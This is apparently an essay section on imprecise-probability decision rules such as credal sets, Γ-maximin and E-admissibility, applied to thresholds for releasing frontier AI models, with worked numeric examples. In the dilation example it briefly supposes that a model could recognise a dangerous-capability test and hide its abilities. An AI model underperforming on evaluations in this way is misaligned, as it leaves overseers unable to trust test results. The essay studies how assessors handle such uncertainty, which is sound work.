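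A developer could collect this kind of evidence about a filter that blocks harmful requests, because a popular chatbot receives so many of them. Collecting it for a yearly limit on catastrophes is much harder. If each year counts as one demand, 50 successes take 50 years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

The general method is called conservative Bayesian inference. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into bands and states only how likely each band is. Every distribution that fits those statements belongs to the credal set. The assessor updates all of them on the test results and accepts the software only if the worst resulting value for the claim being assessed is acceptable. This acceptance rule is an upper-end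 clause and a special case of the worst-case rule Γ-maximin.

Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst distribution depends on the claim. The worst distribution for the next demand may not be the worst for the next thousand, so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each limit. Using the worst single-demand figure in a longer forecast repeats the earlier mistake of treating ten releases as independent when they share the same unknown risk. If a developer is 95% sure that the risk per release is below 1 in 10,000, the worst case for ten releases is about 5.1%. Compounding the worst single-release figure as if the releases were independent would give 40%.

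Every version of the method requires someone to quantify confidence. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to do this for a structured argument that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult, though the attempt could improve the argument.

### Letting the stakes choose the set

Confidence can also be useful without a number. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) starts with a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory near maize fields. Meteorologists disagree somewhat about the probability that fumes will reach the crops, but the governor accepts 1 in 100,000 as a fair upper figure and approves the factory. The project falls through, and a new one would grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The probability that its pollen spreads is the same, but the possible gains and losses are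 both a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates to rely on the figure he accepted before.

Standard expected-value reasoning doesn't account for this hesitation, because multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand doesn't change which option is better. Hill considers the hesitation reasonable. His principle is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it may influence the decision.

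He illustrates it with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. The governor relies on his advisers' estimate for this bet, so its lowest expected value is $9,989.90 and he accepts it. A large bet wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. For this one he relies only on what he knows for certain, so the lowest expected value is −$100,000 and he refuses it. No single set of probabilities produces both choices under a worst-case rule. With a maximum of ten red balls he would accept both bets, and with a maximum of 10,000 he would refuse both.

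Hill therefore replaces the single credal set with several nested ones. The smallest holds the best estimates, and each larger set carries more confidence because it excludes less. In his reactor example, the 95% confidence interval for the failure of a component runs from 2 to 5 in 10,000, and the 99% interval from 0.5 to 6.5 in 10,000. If the limit were 6 in 10,000, the component would pass an upper-end clause at the 95% level but fail it at the 99% level. Hill's "cautiousness coefficient" specifies which set to use for which stakes.

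Bradley, Helgeson and Hill show in *Climate Change Assessments* that the sets need only be ranked by confidence. For rain tomorrow, the smallest set might give a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, the next 0.3 to 0.7, and a third 0.1 to 0.9. Several rival rules require precise weights for how much more confidence one distribution deserves than another. Bradley and colleagues ask why someone who has trouble with precise probabilities would find precise weights easier. Hill's rule can use a ranking expressed in words, and the UN's climate panel already publishes one.

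A regulator that lowers the limit to be stricter about severe harms treats well-understood and poorly understood risks alike. Suppose the limit is 10 in 100,000 and two risks both have a best estimate of 2 in 100,000. Because of long experience with the first risk, even its widest interval reaches only 3 in 100,000, while the widest interval for the second reaches 50 in 100,000. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would block both, whereas keeping the limit and applying it to the top of the widest interval would block only the second, for which the evidence is weak.

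The stakes are hard to measure for AI. Hill measures them by the worst consequence an option could have. Nearly every frontier release could conceivably lead to some catastrophe, so a regulator using that measure would choose the widest set every time, and the ranking would make no difference. A workable rule would probably tie the stakes to the specific harm being assessed, such as an attack that kills dozens or one that kills millions. The regulator would also have to match sets to stakes in advance. Otherwise, a developer could pick the confidence level after seeing which one its model passes.

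### Where the set should end

An interval may seem to repeat the false precision of a single probability at both endpoints. If the evidence is too weak to distinguish 3 in 100,000 from 4 in 100,000, it is also too weak to show that the interval should stop at exactly 1 in 1,000. Bradley and colleagues note that a set containing every distribution logically consistent with the evidence is likely to be very wide and lead to excessive caution. Leaving out the implausible distributions requires choosing a cutoff for plausibility.

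Ranked sets are only a partial answer, because they tie the choice of set to the stakes but leave someone to decide where "high confidence" ends. Lyon (2017) models imprecise belief as a kind of vagueness, which fits the suspicion that there is no exact boundary, but a public rule still needs a definite one to compare with the limit.

The exact edge of the interval matters only when it is close to the limit. In the three-factor case, the top of the interval is 10⁻³ and the limit is 10⁻⁴. The analyst could lower the top to 2 × 10⁻⁴ or raise it to 10⁻², and the release would still fail the upper-end clause. If a small shift in the edge would change the verdict, the analyst should report that.

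### When evidence widens the interval

New evidence can widen an interval, an effect called dilation. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 1% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the limit is 5%. A test for the ability gives the right answer with probability *r*, whether or not the model has the ability. But the model may recognise the test and hide what it can do, so *r* could be anything from 10% to 90%.

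If the result is "dangerous", the probability that the model has the ability becomes

0.01*r* / (0.01*r* + 0.99(1 − *r*)),

which is 0.1% when *r* is 10% and 8.3% when *r* is 90%. If the result is "safe", the range is the same, with the two ends reversed. The model met the 5% limit before the test, and it fails an upper-end clause after the test whatever the result. A developer who can work this out in advance has a reason not to test.

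Critics often count dilation against imprecise probabilities. Eva and Stern reply in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not merely a product of imprecise probabilities. The widening also makes sense in the example. Before the test, the value of *r* doesn't matter, because every possible value gives an average of 1% across the two results. After the test, interpreting the result requires knowing whether the test is reliable or misleading, which nobody knows.

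A regulator can fix this by checking the test before using it. If trials on models with known abilities show that *r* is at least 50%, a "safe" result can no longer push the upper probability above 1%. If they show that *r* is at least 90%, a "safe" result lowers the upper probability to about 0.1%. A rule could also require the test, so that a developer gains nothing by avoiding it.

### Learning from total ignorance

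An analyst who knows nothing about a risk might start with an interval from 0 to 1, but she may then never learn anything about it. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines this objection to sets that admit every probability function compatible with the evidence.

Counting an opinion as a number of past observations, as before, shows how this happens. Suppose one member of the credal set is equivalent to having seen a safeguard fail 9,900 out of 10,000 tests. After 100 real tests without a failure, that member still gives a chance of failure of 9,900/10,100, or 98%. If the number of assumed past tests has no limit, the set always contains a member with more of them, and the upper probability of failure stays near 1 however many real tests the safeguard passes.

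The simplest way to avoid this "belief inertia" is to leave out of the set any priors that barely respond to evidence. If no prior may carry more weight than two observations, the interval can still start at almost 0 to 1, but after 100 tests without a failure the upper probability is at most 2/102, or about 2%. Roughly 20,000 such tests would bring it down to 1 in 10,000. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) argues that belief inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. The limit of two observations is still a judgement, and a limit of ten would give an upper probability of about 9% after the same 100 tests.

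*Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) uses ranked sets instead. Under its rule, a person who receives new information keeps the conditional beliefs they hold with more confidence and gives up those they hold with less. This avoids the trouble several standard rules have with complete ignorance.

Conservative Bayesian inference has a milder form of the problem. Bishop and colleagues' expert was 95% sure that the system would fail on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. However long the system runs without failing, the worst case can never fall below 1 in 2,000, because the set always includes a distribution that puts the whole 95% at exactly that value. The bound can fall further if the expert gives the system some chance of being perfect. With a 50% chance, 1,000 successes bring it down to about 1 in 5,000. An engineer might defend a 50% chance of perfection for a small, thoroughly checked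 program, but hardly for a large AI model.

### Explaining an interval

Officials and the public may find a range such as "between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000" unhelpful, or read it as an admission that the analysts know nothing. The forum post *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends giving one number and saying how easily it would change. An analyst might report a probability of 3 in 100,000 and add that one serious incident would raise the estimate to 40 in 100,000.

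That informs a reader clearly, but it doesn't settle whether the release meets a limit of 10 in 100,000. A regulator would have to decide whether to compare the limit with the 3 or the 40, which is much like choosing between the ends of an interval.

Reports can give the quality of the evidence alongside the numbers. Wilson and colleagues find some agreement among risk scientists that probabilities are more informative and trustworthy when analysts also judge how strong the underlying knowledge is. Ranked sets lead to a similar format, in which the same evidence supports a narrow range with medium confidence and a wide one with high confidence. A published comment recommended against adopting a proposal to make the climate panel's use of this format more systematic, and *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) defends the proposal.

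## Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule

An upper-end clause can only accept or refuse a release. Regulators often have to choose among several kinds of release, and then the benefits matter as well as the risk. Γ-maximin applies the same caution to that choice. For each option, the analyst finds the lowest expected value that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. If *C* is the credal set and E_P is the expected value under a distribution *P*, the rule is to choose the option *d* that maximises

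min over *P* in *C* of E_P[payoff of *d*].

Γ (gamma) is a traditional symbol for the set of distributions.

### A release decision with four options

Suppose a new model may give attackers real help, and the evidence is consistent with any probability *p* of such help from 0.01 to 0.30. Officials consider four options and score the results in points.

| Option | Payoff without real help | Payoff with real help | Expected value at *p* = 0.01 | Expected value at *p* = 0.30 |
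|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 10 | −90 | 9 | −20 |
| Light restriction | 7 | −40 | 6.53 | −7.1 |
| Strict access | 6 | −10 | 5.84 | 1.2 |
| Strict access after a delay | 5 | −11 | 4.84 | 0.2 |

The expected value of open release is 10 − 100*p*, which falls as *p* rises. The expected values of the other three options also fall, so all four are lowest at *p* = 0.30. Those lowest values are −20, −7.1, 1.2 and 0.2, so the rule picks strict access, which has the highest, 1.2.

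Maximin, a simpler rule, compares only the options' worst outcomes. These are −90, −40, −10 and −11, so maximin also picks strict access, but it would do so however unlikely real help was. Γ-maximin's choice can change with evidence about the probabilities. If new research lowered the top of the range from 0.30 to 0.03, the lowest expected values would be 7, 5.59, 5.52 and 4.52, and Γ-maximin would pick open release. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, notes that the two rules agree when the analyst knows nothing about the probabilities, because the credal set then includes distributions that make each option's worst outcome certain.

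### The axioms behind the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, derived the rule from six axioms about a person's preferences. Four are standard:

- The person can rank any two options, and the rankings form a consistent order.
- If one option is better than a second, mixing in a small enough chance of something worse leaves it better.
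- An option that is at least as good in every possible state of the world is at least as good overall.
- The person is not indifferent between all options.

The other two axioms are less common. Certainty-independence requires that someone who prefers strict access to open release keep that preference when a coin toss decides whether they get the option they chose or a fixed payoff. Ordinary expected-utility theory requires the same when any third option, including an uncertain one, replaces the fixed payoff. Gilboa and Schmeidler objected that this stronger requirement ignores hedging.

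Suppose one investment pays 10 if attackers steal a model, another pays 10 if they misuse it as customers, and exactly one of these will happen. If the probability of theft is between 0.3 and 0.7, the lowest expected value of each investment is 3. A fair coin toss between the two has an expected value of 5 whatever the probability of theft. Under ordinary theory, a person who is indifferent between the investments must also be indifferent between either one and the toss. The sixth axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires only that the toss be at least as good as either investment, so the person may prefer the toss.

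Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all six axioms ranks options by their lowest expected value over a closed, convex set of distributions, and that these preferences determine the set uniquely. The rule also matches the choices many people make in Ellsberg's urn. It ranks a bet on red, which wins with probability 1/3, above a bet on blue, which has a lower probability of zero. It ranks "not red", which wins with probability 2/3, above "not blue", which has a lower probability of 1/3.

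The theorem gives regulators limited support because it derives the set from a person's choices and does not show that the set matches the evidence. Nehring (2016) points out that we can't formally infer anything beyond behaviour, such as a person's beliefs, from behaviour alone. A regulator could satisfy every axiom while using a set that is wider, or much narrower, than the evidence leaves open.

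### Giving the best case some weight

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in notes for the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. His rule takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best outcomes. With a credal set, the analyst can average the lowest and highest expected values instead. If the worst case has weight *w*, the scores are

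open release: 9 − 29*w*
light restriction: 6.53 − 13.63*w*
strict access: 5.84 − 4.64*w*.

Open release scores highest if *w* is below about 0.13, and strict access scores highest above that. Light restriction never scores highest, and the delayed version always scores one point less than strict access. A regulator who gives the two cases equal weight therefore chooses strict access, as does one who looks only at the worst case.

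But the weight has no obvious source. In this example, choosing *w* amounts to choosing a point probability of 0.01 + 0.29*w*, because every option does worst at the same end of the range. A weight of 0.13 corresponds to a probability of about 4.8%. Evidence that can't support a point probability can't support a weight either, so the weight has to be a policy choice about how cautious to be.

### Dependence on the edge of the set

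Open release and strict access have the same expected value when *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. Γ-maximin therefore picks open release if the top of the range is below 0.048 and strict access if it is higher. The bottom of the range has no effect. If the top is 0.30, the rule picks strict access whether the bottom is 0.01 or 0.25, even though 0.25 would be a much worse assessment of the model.

A wide probability range can make every option look bad. If the top of the range were 0.90, the options' lowest expected values would be −80, −35.3, −8.4 and −9.4. A commenter in the forum thread *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* objects that a worst-case rule then just picks the least catastrophic of several catastrophic-looking options. Troffaes notes that the rule usually picks a single option even under complete ignorance. This is convenient for a regulator who has to decide, but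 a single recommendation doesn't reflect how little is known.

One reply is to make the boundary of the set less sharp. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) describes a more general rule that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini derived in 2006 by weakening certainty-independence. Their rule adds a penalty to the expected value under each distribution and takes the lowest total. Less plausible distributions get larger penalties. Γ-maximin is the special case with no penalty inside the set and an infinite penalty outside it.

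Suppose keeping the model unreleased is worth 0 points, and the top of the range rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Under Γ-maximin, the value of strict access falls from 1.2 to −0.4, so the regulator blocks the model. Now suppose a penalty of half a point for every percentage point of *p* above 10% is added to each option's total. The lowest total for strict access is then 4.4, at *p* = 0.10, and raising the top of the range does not change it. Open release still scores −15, because its losses grow faster than the penalty. An unlikely distribution therefore counts against an option only if the option would do very badly under it.

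Using penalties is an improvement when analysts can't defend an exact boundary for the set of probabilities, but they then have to defend the penalties. Hill's approach only requires ranking sets by confidence, which may be easier to agree on.

### Neglect of benefits

Suppose the payoff from open release without real help were 30 points instead of 10. At *p* = 0.01, open release would have an expected value of 28.8, against 5.84 for strict access. But at *p* = 0.30 its expected value would be −6, so the rule would still pick strict access. The payoff would have to exceed 40 points to change the decision.

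The rule can also give up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 whatever happens. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected value is between 2.28 and 2.70. The rule selects the sure 2.35, which avoids a possible loss of 0.07 in expected value but gives up a possible gain of 0.35. At every probability in the range, some other option in the example has a higher expected value than the sure 2.35.

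Allowing random mixtures of options fixes this case. Suppose a third option pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Someone who takes the second option with 80% probability and the third with 20% expects 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The rule ranks this mixture above the sure 2.35. But few regulators could defend deciding a release by lottery.

Γ-maximin does count benefits, using the probabilities that are worst for each option. Much of its apparent neglect of benefits comes from leaving the harms of caution out of the payoffs. If defenders would use an open model to find and fix flaws in hospital software, strict access should get a lower payoff for the flaws that remain. When withholding a model is dangerous too, the worst case for strict access may be as bad as the worst case for release. If officials still think the rule gives up too much benefit, they can use a narrower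 set of probabilities or the Hurwicz rule, and should say so publicly.

### Reversals and unwanted information

In an earlier example, a model had exactly a 1% chance of having a dangerous ability, and a test for it was right between 10% and 90% of the time. Either test result widened the 1% probability to a range of 0.1% to 8.3%. Suppose this ability is what gives attackers real help in the four-option decision.

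Before the test, *p* is 1%, and the expected value is 9 points for open release and 5.84 for strict access, so officials who follow the rule choose open release. After either result, the lowest expected value is 1.67 for open release and 4.67 for strict access, so they choose strict access. If they look ahead, they can see that they will switch whatever the test shows and, by their present estimate, lose 3.16 points. They would therefore refuse the test even if it were free, and would give up as much as 3.16 points to avoid it. Elga noted this flaw in the rule.

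Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, link such inconsistency over time to the rule's violation of the ordinary independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened. But they also prove that if the rule ranks each of several bets strictly above not betting, those bets can't together guarantee a loss.

Officials could avoid the reversal by choosing a complete plan before the test. The plan "open release whatever the result" is worth 9 points. The plan "open release after a 'safe' result, strict access after a 'dangerous' one" is worth 5.04 + 4.76*r*, where *r* is the probability that the test is right. At *r* = 10%, this is 5.5 points. The rule therefore favours running the test and ignoring the result, but officials at least no longer have a reason to give up anything to avoid the test.

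Sticking to that plan would be hard after a "dangerous" result, when the probability of real help might be 8.3%. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses an update rule designed to keep later choices consistent with the original plan. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent still counts the reward it would have earned in them under each distribution. So far the agents have handled only small problems in which the state doesn't change. Planning everything in advance also becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. For this reason, Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, solve their trees one step at a time and accept that the result may differ from the best complete plan.

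A more practical fix for a regulator is to find out the test's reliability, *r*. If trials show that *r* is at least 90%, acting on the result is worth at least 9.3 points, compared with 9 for ignoring it. The break-even reliability is about 83%. Below that, acting on the result could be worse than having no test, so the officials' reluctance is partly a sensible response to a test that might be misleading.

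### Using the rule to choose a decision rule

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, thinks a bad result in one sequence of decisions is weak evidence against a rule, because the rule may do well in other sequences. He proposes testing a decision rule by using it to choose among decision rules before knowing which decision one will face. If the rule ranks another above itself, he argues, it can't be the correct account of rational choice, since following the correct account can't be irrational.

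Γ-maximin sometimes fails this test. Pettigrew considers decisions with two options and two states, and treats all payoffs between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a person's probability for the first state ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, using Γ-maximin has a lower worst-case expected value than maximising expected value at the midpoint, 0.2. *Choosing How to Choose*, a later paper by Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), also finds that Γ-maximin undermines itself under some kinds of uncertainty about the coming decision.

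The earlier choice between customer checks and better security shows how this happens. Each measure gains $15 million if it addresses the real danger and loses $10 million if it doesn't, and the probability that the danger is theft runs from 10% to 80%. Suppose a coin toss determines which measure officials will be asked to approve, so they can't review the two together. Γ-maximin rejects whichever one comes up, for a value of zero. But a policy of approving whichever one comes up has an expected value of

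½ × $15 million − ½ × $10 million = $2.5 million,

whatever the probability of theft. By its lowest expected value, that policy beats using Γ-maximin case by case. The case-by-case method assumes that theft is likely when it judges the checks and unlikely when it judges the security, although only one probability can be right.

The example depends on knowing the odds of each request. If officials had no idea which measure would come up, the approval policy could lose $7.5 million in expectation, and the rule would favour rejecting both. Pettigrew finds that maximin and the Hurwicz rule, which use no probabilities, do recommend themselves. Maximin passes this test easily because every decision rule has the same worst outcome in his set-up.

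The objection gives a regulator good reason to apply Γ-maximin to a standing policy instead of to each request. It is a weaker reason to abandon the rule, because a regulator rarely knows the mix of future requests well enough to calculate which policy is best.

### Unknown probabilities and bad outcomes

Γ-maximin builds in caution about unknown probabilities, but when a probability is known, it ranks options by expected value. If *p* is known to be 1%, the rule selects open release despite the 1% chance of losing 90 points. Someone who finds that chance unacceptable has a different kind of caution, about bad outcomes.

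*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* uses a separate setting for each of the two. α sets the width of the credal set, and τ sets the share of outcomes, starting from the worst, to average. This average is called conditional value-at-risk. At τ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and the method becomes Γ-maximin. As τ approaches zero, the result comes to depend only on the worst outcome possible under the credal set.

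In the release decision, suppose *p* is known to be 1% and τ is 5%. The worst 5% of outcomes for open release are a 1% chance of −90 and a 4% chance of 10, which average −10. The average is −2.4 for light restriction, 2.8 for strict access and 1.8 for the delayed version. The method selects strict access even though the probability is known.

Γ-maximin would give the same four figures if the upper end of *p* were 20%. Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes is equivalent to treating bad outcomes as up to 20 times as likely as they are, and bank capital rules contain a measure of the same form. Officials who widen a probability interval because they dread the outcome can therefore reach the decision they want, but they misreport the evidence. They should report the interval that the evidence supports and state the extra caution separately.

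The paper's driving test shows why both settings matter. A simulated car can take a safe detour or a short route that crashes in about 27% of drives but still has the better average outcome. One agent judges each route by the average of its worst outcomes but relies on a single best estimate of the crash probability, so it takes the short route as long as its data contain no crashes. An agent that also uses a credal set avoids the short route at every amount of data tested, at first because the crash probability is unknown and later because it is known to be high. The test didn't include an agent that combines a credal set with ordinary averages. Such an agent would presumably avoid the short route at first and take it once the 27% was well established.

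### The threshold clause

For a single release, Γ-maximin leads to an upper-end clause and also gives a way to set the limit. Suppose a release gains *b* points without real help and loses *L* points with it, and keeping the model unreleased is worth zero. The lowest expected value of the release is positive when the upper probability of real help is below

*b* / (*b* + *L*).

For strict access this is 6/16, or 37.5%. Open release also has to beat strict access, which lowers its limit to 4.8%. The clause could read: "The developer may release the model openly if the upper probability of real help is at most 4.8%, and under strict access if it is at most 37.5%. Otherwise the developer may not release the model." If the upper probability is 30%, a developer that wants an open release would need evidence that lowers it by more than a factor of six.

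To apply this clause, the analyst has to defend only the top of the range, because the bottom doesn't affect the result. The analyst also has to put the benefits and harms of every option on one scale, which a plain limit on probability doesn't require. The limit is sensitive to that scale. If real help under open release took away 50 points instead of 90, the limit for open release would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%. The analyst must add up a release's different kinds of harm under each distribution before taking the worst case, as with the urn.

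## E-admissibility and maximality

Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule, usually selects one option even when the evidence gives little reason to prefer it to the others. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility only exclude options. If more than one remains, officials need another way to choose between them.

### What each rule excludes

The rules differ in what it takes to exclude an option *d*:

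- Interval dominance excludes *d* if another option's lowest expected value is above *d*'s highest.
- Maximality excludes *d* if a single alternative has a higher expected value than *d* under every distribution in the credal set.
- E-admissibility excludes *d* if, under every distribution in the set, some alternative has a higher expected value. It need not be the same alternative each time.

The term "maximal" comes from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice, and Walley applied it to imprecise probabilities. Levi proposed E-admissibility in 1974.

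Maximality and E-admissibility are easy to confuse. With *C* as the credal set and E_P as the expected value under a distribution *P*, the conditions for keeping *d* are:

maximal: for every alternative *e*, there is a *P* in *C* with E_P[*d*] ≥ E_P[*e*]
E-admissible: there is a *P* in *C* such that, for every alternative *e*, E_P[*d*] ≥ E_P[*e*].

An E-admissible option matches or beats all its rivals under a single distribution, while a maximal option may need a different distribution for each rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, and every maximal option also survives interval dominance. Of the six options in Troffaes's coin example, interval dominance keeps five, maximality four and E-admissibility three.

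### The release decision again

In the four-option release decision, the probability *p* that a model gives attackers real help lies between 0.01 and 0.30. The expected values are 10 − 100*p* for open release, 7 − 47*p* for light restriction, 6 − 16*p* for strict access, and 5 − 16*p* for strict access after a delay.

Interval dominance keeps all four because the best of their lowest values is 1.2, for strict access, and even the delayed version can reach 4.84. This is too lenient, since the delayed version is one point worse than strict access at every value of *p*. Interval dominance compares strict access at *p* = 0.30 with the delayed version at *p* = 0.01, although *p* must be the same for both. Subtracting two risk intervals that share a baseline is the same mistake.

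Troffaes still finds interval dominance useful as a quick first pass, because it never excludes an option that the stricter rules would keep. For 100 options, it takes 200 calculations of a lowest or highest value, while comparing every pair for maximality takes 9,900.

Maximality rules out the delayed version but keeps light restriction, which beats open release when *p* is above 0.057 and beats strict access when *p* is below 0.032. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so E-admissibility rules out light restriction too. Open release is best when *p* is below about 0.048, and strict access is best above that.

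| Option | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
| Light restriction | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Rejects |
| Strict access | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Picks |
| Strict access after a delay | Keeps | Drops | Drops | Rejects |

Changing the bottom of the range can affect which options remain under maximality and E-admissibility, but not under Γ-maximin. If new research raised the bottom from 0.01 to 0.05, only strict access would remain under either of the first two rules. If research instead lowered the top from 0.30 to 0.03, only open release would remain, even under interval dominance.

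### The limits of pairwise comparison

Maximality compares options two at a time. An official who compares light restriction with open release, and then with strict access, finds no reason to reject light restriction either time. The reason appears only when the official compares all three together. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) therefore describes maximality as a local criterion and E-admissibility as a global one.

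The list of options can therefore change the result. If a developer left strict access off the list, the delayed version would pass both rules. Light restriction would also become E-admissible, because it would be the best remaining option for *p* between about 0.057 and 0.065. A framework that uses either rule should fix the list in advance, so that a developer can't make a poor option pass by leaving out a better one.

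Schervish and colleagues prove that if the credal set is closed and an option is not E-admissible, some lottery over the E-admissible options beats it under every distribution. Pairwise comparison of the options leaves out these lotteries. One lottery that beats light restriction gives open release a 30% chance and strict access a 70% chance. Its average payoff is 7.2 points without real help and −34 with it, while light restriction pays 7 and −40. If officials could choose by lottery, maximality would exclude light restriction too, and the two rules would agree.

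That agreement can fail when the credal set lacks part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues give a three-state case in which one option is not best under any distribution in the set, yet no lottery over the other options beats it under all of them. Adding a single boundary point to the set makes the option E-admissible. The option is maximal with or without that point, so no series of pairwise comparisons can fully replace E-admissibility. This hardly matters for a public threshold, since a range such as "1% to 30%" normally includes its ends. The two rules differ in practice because regulators don't use lotteries.

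### Compromises and hedges

Levi considers maximality too lax because it ignores how much better or worse one option is than another. His *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) describes two opposite bets on an event of unknown probability, where a person may take either bet or neither. If each bet wins $55 or loses $45, one of them always has a positive expected value, so taking neither is never best. If each wins $45 or loses $55, taking neither is best when the probability is between 45% and 55%. E-admissibility permits taking neither only in the second case, but maximality permits it in both.

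The release decision has the same feature. If light restriction had a payoff of 8 points instead of 7 in the case without real help, it would be the best option for *p* between about 0.038 and 0.063. Light restriction is maximal with either payoff but E-admissible only with 8.

This matters when officials disagree, because a middle option is an easy compromise. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, imagines two leaders who share the same values but disagree about a war's prospects. One ranks staying first, a phased withdrawal second and leaving at once third, and the other ranks them in reverse. If both think the phased withdrawal is closer in value to their worst option than to their best, it isn't best under any weighted average of their probabilities. E-admissibility therefore forbids the phased withdrawal when all three options are available, but permits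 it when only one of the other two is.

But E-admissibility can also exclude a sensible hedge. Suppose a developer can spend its security budget on preventing theft, on checking customers, or on both. With payoffs taken from Schervish and colleagues, spending the whole budget on one measure is worth 1 point if it addresses the main danger and nothing otherwise, while splitting the budget is worth 0.4 either way. The probability that theft is the main danger is between 25% and 75%. At every probability in that range, at least one of the single measures has an expected value of 0.5 or more, so E-admissibility excludes the split. Γ-maximin picks the split, because its expected value is always 0.4, while that of each single measure could be as low as 0.25.

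A regulator who values hedging has a reason to prefer maximality here. That reason is weaker for light restriction, which can fall 8.3 points short of the best option, than for strict access, which never falls more than 3.16 points short. E-admissibility seems the better rule for the release decision, but officials should check what it has excluded before relying on it.

### Choosing between release and restriction

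Open release and strict access are both E-admissible, so a framework must specify what to do next. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) points out that rules like E-admissibility need an additional convention for selecting or reporting an option, and recommends fixing the decision rule before anyone sees the results.

Levi allows a second rule that applies only to the E-admissible options. One version picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. Here that is strict access, which Γ-maximin also picks, but the two rules can disagree. In the budget example, Γ-maximin picks the split, while Levi's first stage excludes it and his second leaves the two specialised measures tied. If the first stage used maximality instead, the result would always match Γ-maximin's, because Γ-maximin's choice is always among the maximal options.

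Levi doesn't require this particular second rule. He treats it as an expression of what the decision maker values once the probabilities can't narrow the options further, and he accepts that others might value something else. Reversibility is a good candidate for the second rule in an AI release decision, because officials can widen access later but a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. This favours strict access if useful evidence is likely to arrive. If the payoffs already include the value of keeping options open, officials will count it twice.

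A written default is simpler. It could select the most restrictive surviving option, which here is strict access, or the least restrictive, which here is open release. The default determines who has the burden of proof, as the choice between upper-end and lower-end clauses does. A developer that writes its default after seeing the test results can pick the one that gives the outcome it wants.

An analyst can also measure how much of the credal set supports each option. Jansen and colleagues propose several measures, including the greatest distance between two distributions that both make the option best. In the release decision, open release is best over a range of 3.8 percentage points and strict access over a range of 25. But the ranges are much closer in size on a logarithmic scale, where they span factors of 4.8 and 6.3 respectively. Treating the wider range as more probable would also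 reintroduce the weights that the analyst could not justify.

Finally, the developer could refer the case to a regulator, with a list of the surviving options and the values of *p* that favour each. This takes the decision away from the company that profits from release, which seems right when the evidence doesn't settle the choice. But referral takes time, and in this example delay loses a point whatever *p* is. The framework could avoid that loss by allowing strict access while the regulator decides.

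### Do these rules permit too much?

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) illustrates how permissive maximality can be by comparing the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. Granting a wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a young child's life with bed nets at about $4,500. Bed nets therefore look like the obvious choice for someone who wants to do the most good.

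But saving lives also affects population, economic growth and technology, which may in turn affect the risk of human extinction. Nobody knows how large these effects are, or even whether they are good or bad overall. Mogensen argues that a tiny change in the probability of extinction could outweigh all the direct benefits. A credal set that reflects this ignorance plausibly contains some distribution under which granting wishes has the higher expected value. Maximality then permits giving to either charity.

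With only two options, E-admissibility gives the same result as maximality, but it might be stricter when there are more. Under a distribution where bed nets do badly because they increase the population, family planning may do even better than granting wishes. Mogensen isn't sure that every such worry about bed nets has an alternative that reliably beats granting wishes. He concedes that he can't prove the credal set must be so wide, and he is inclined to think the usual ranking of charities is right.

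In a release assessment, analysts who count every remote effect of releasing or withholding a model may likewise be unable to exclude any option. A regulator can limit the problem by specifying in advance which harms and benefits count and over what period, but the assessment will then ignore some effects that might matter.

The forum post *a note against the maximality rule* objects that the rule discards information inside the probability interval. In its example, the probability that a pause in AI development reduces existential risk is between 45% and 65%. Maximality permits supporting a pause, opposing it or doing nothing, as it would if the probability were exactly 50%, although most of the interval is above 50%.

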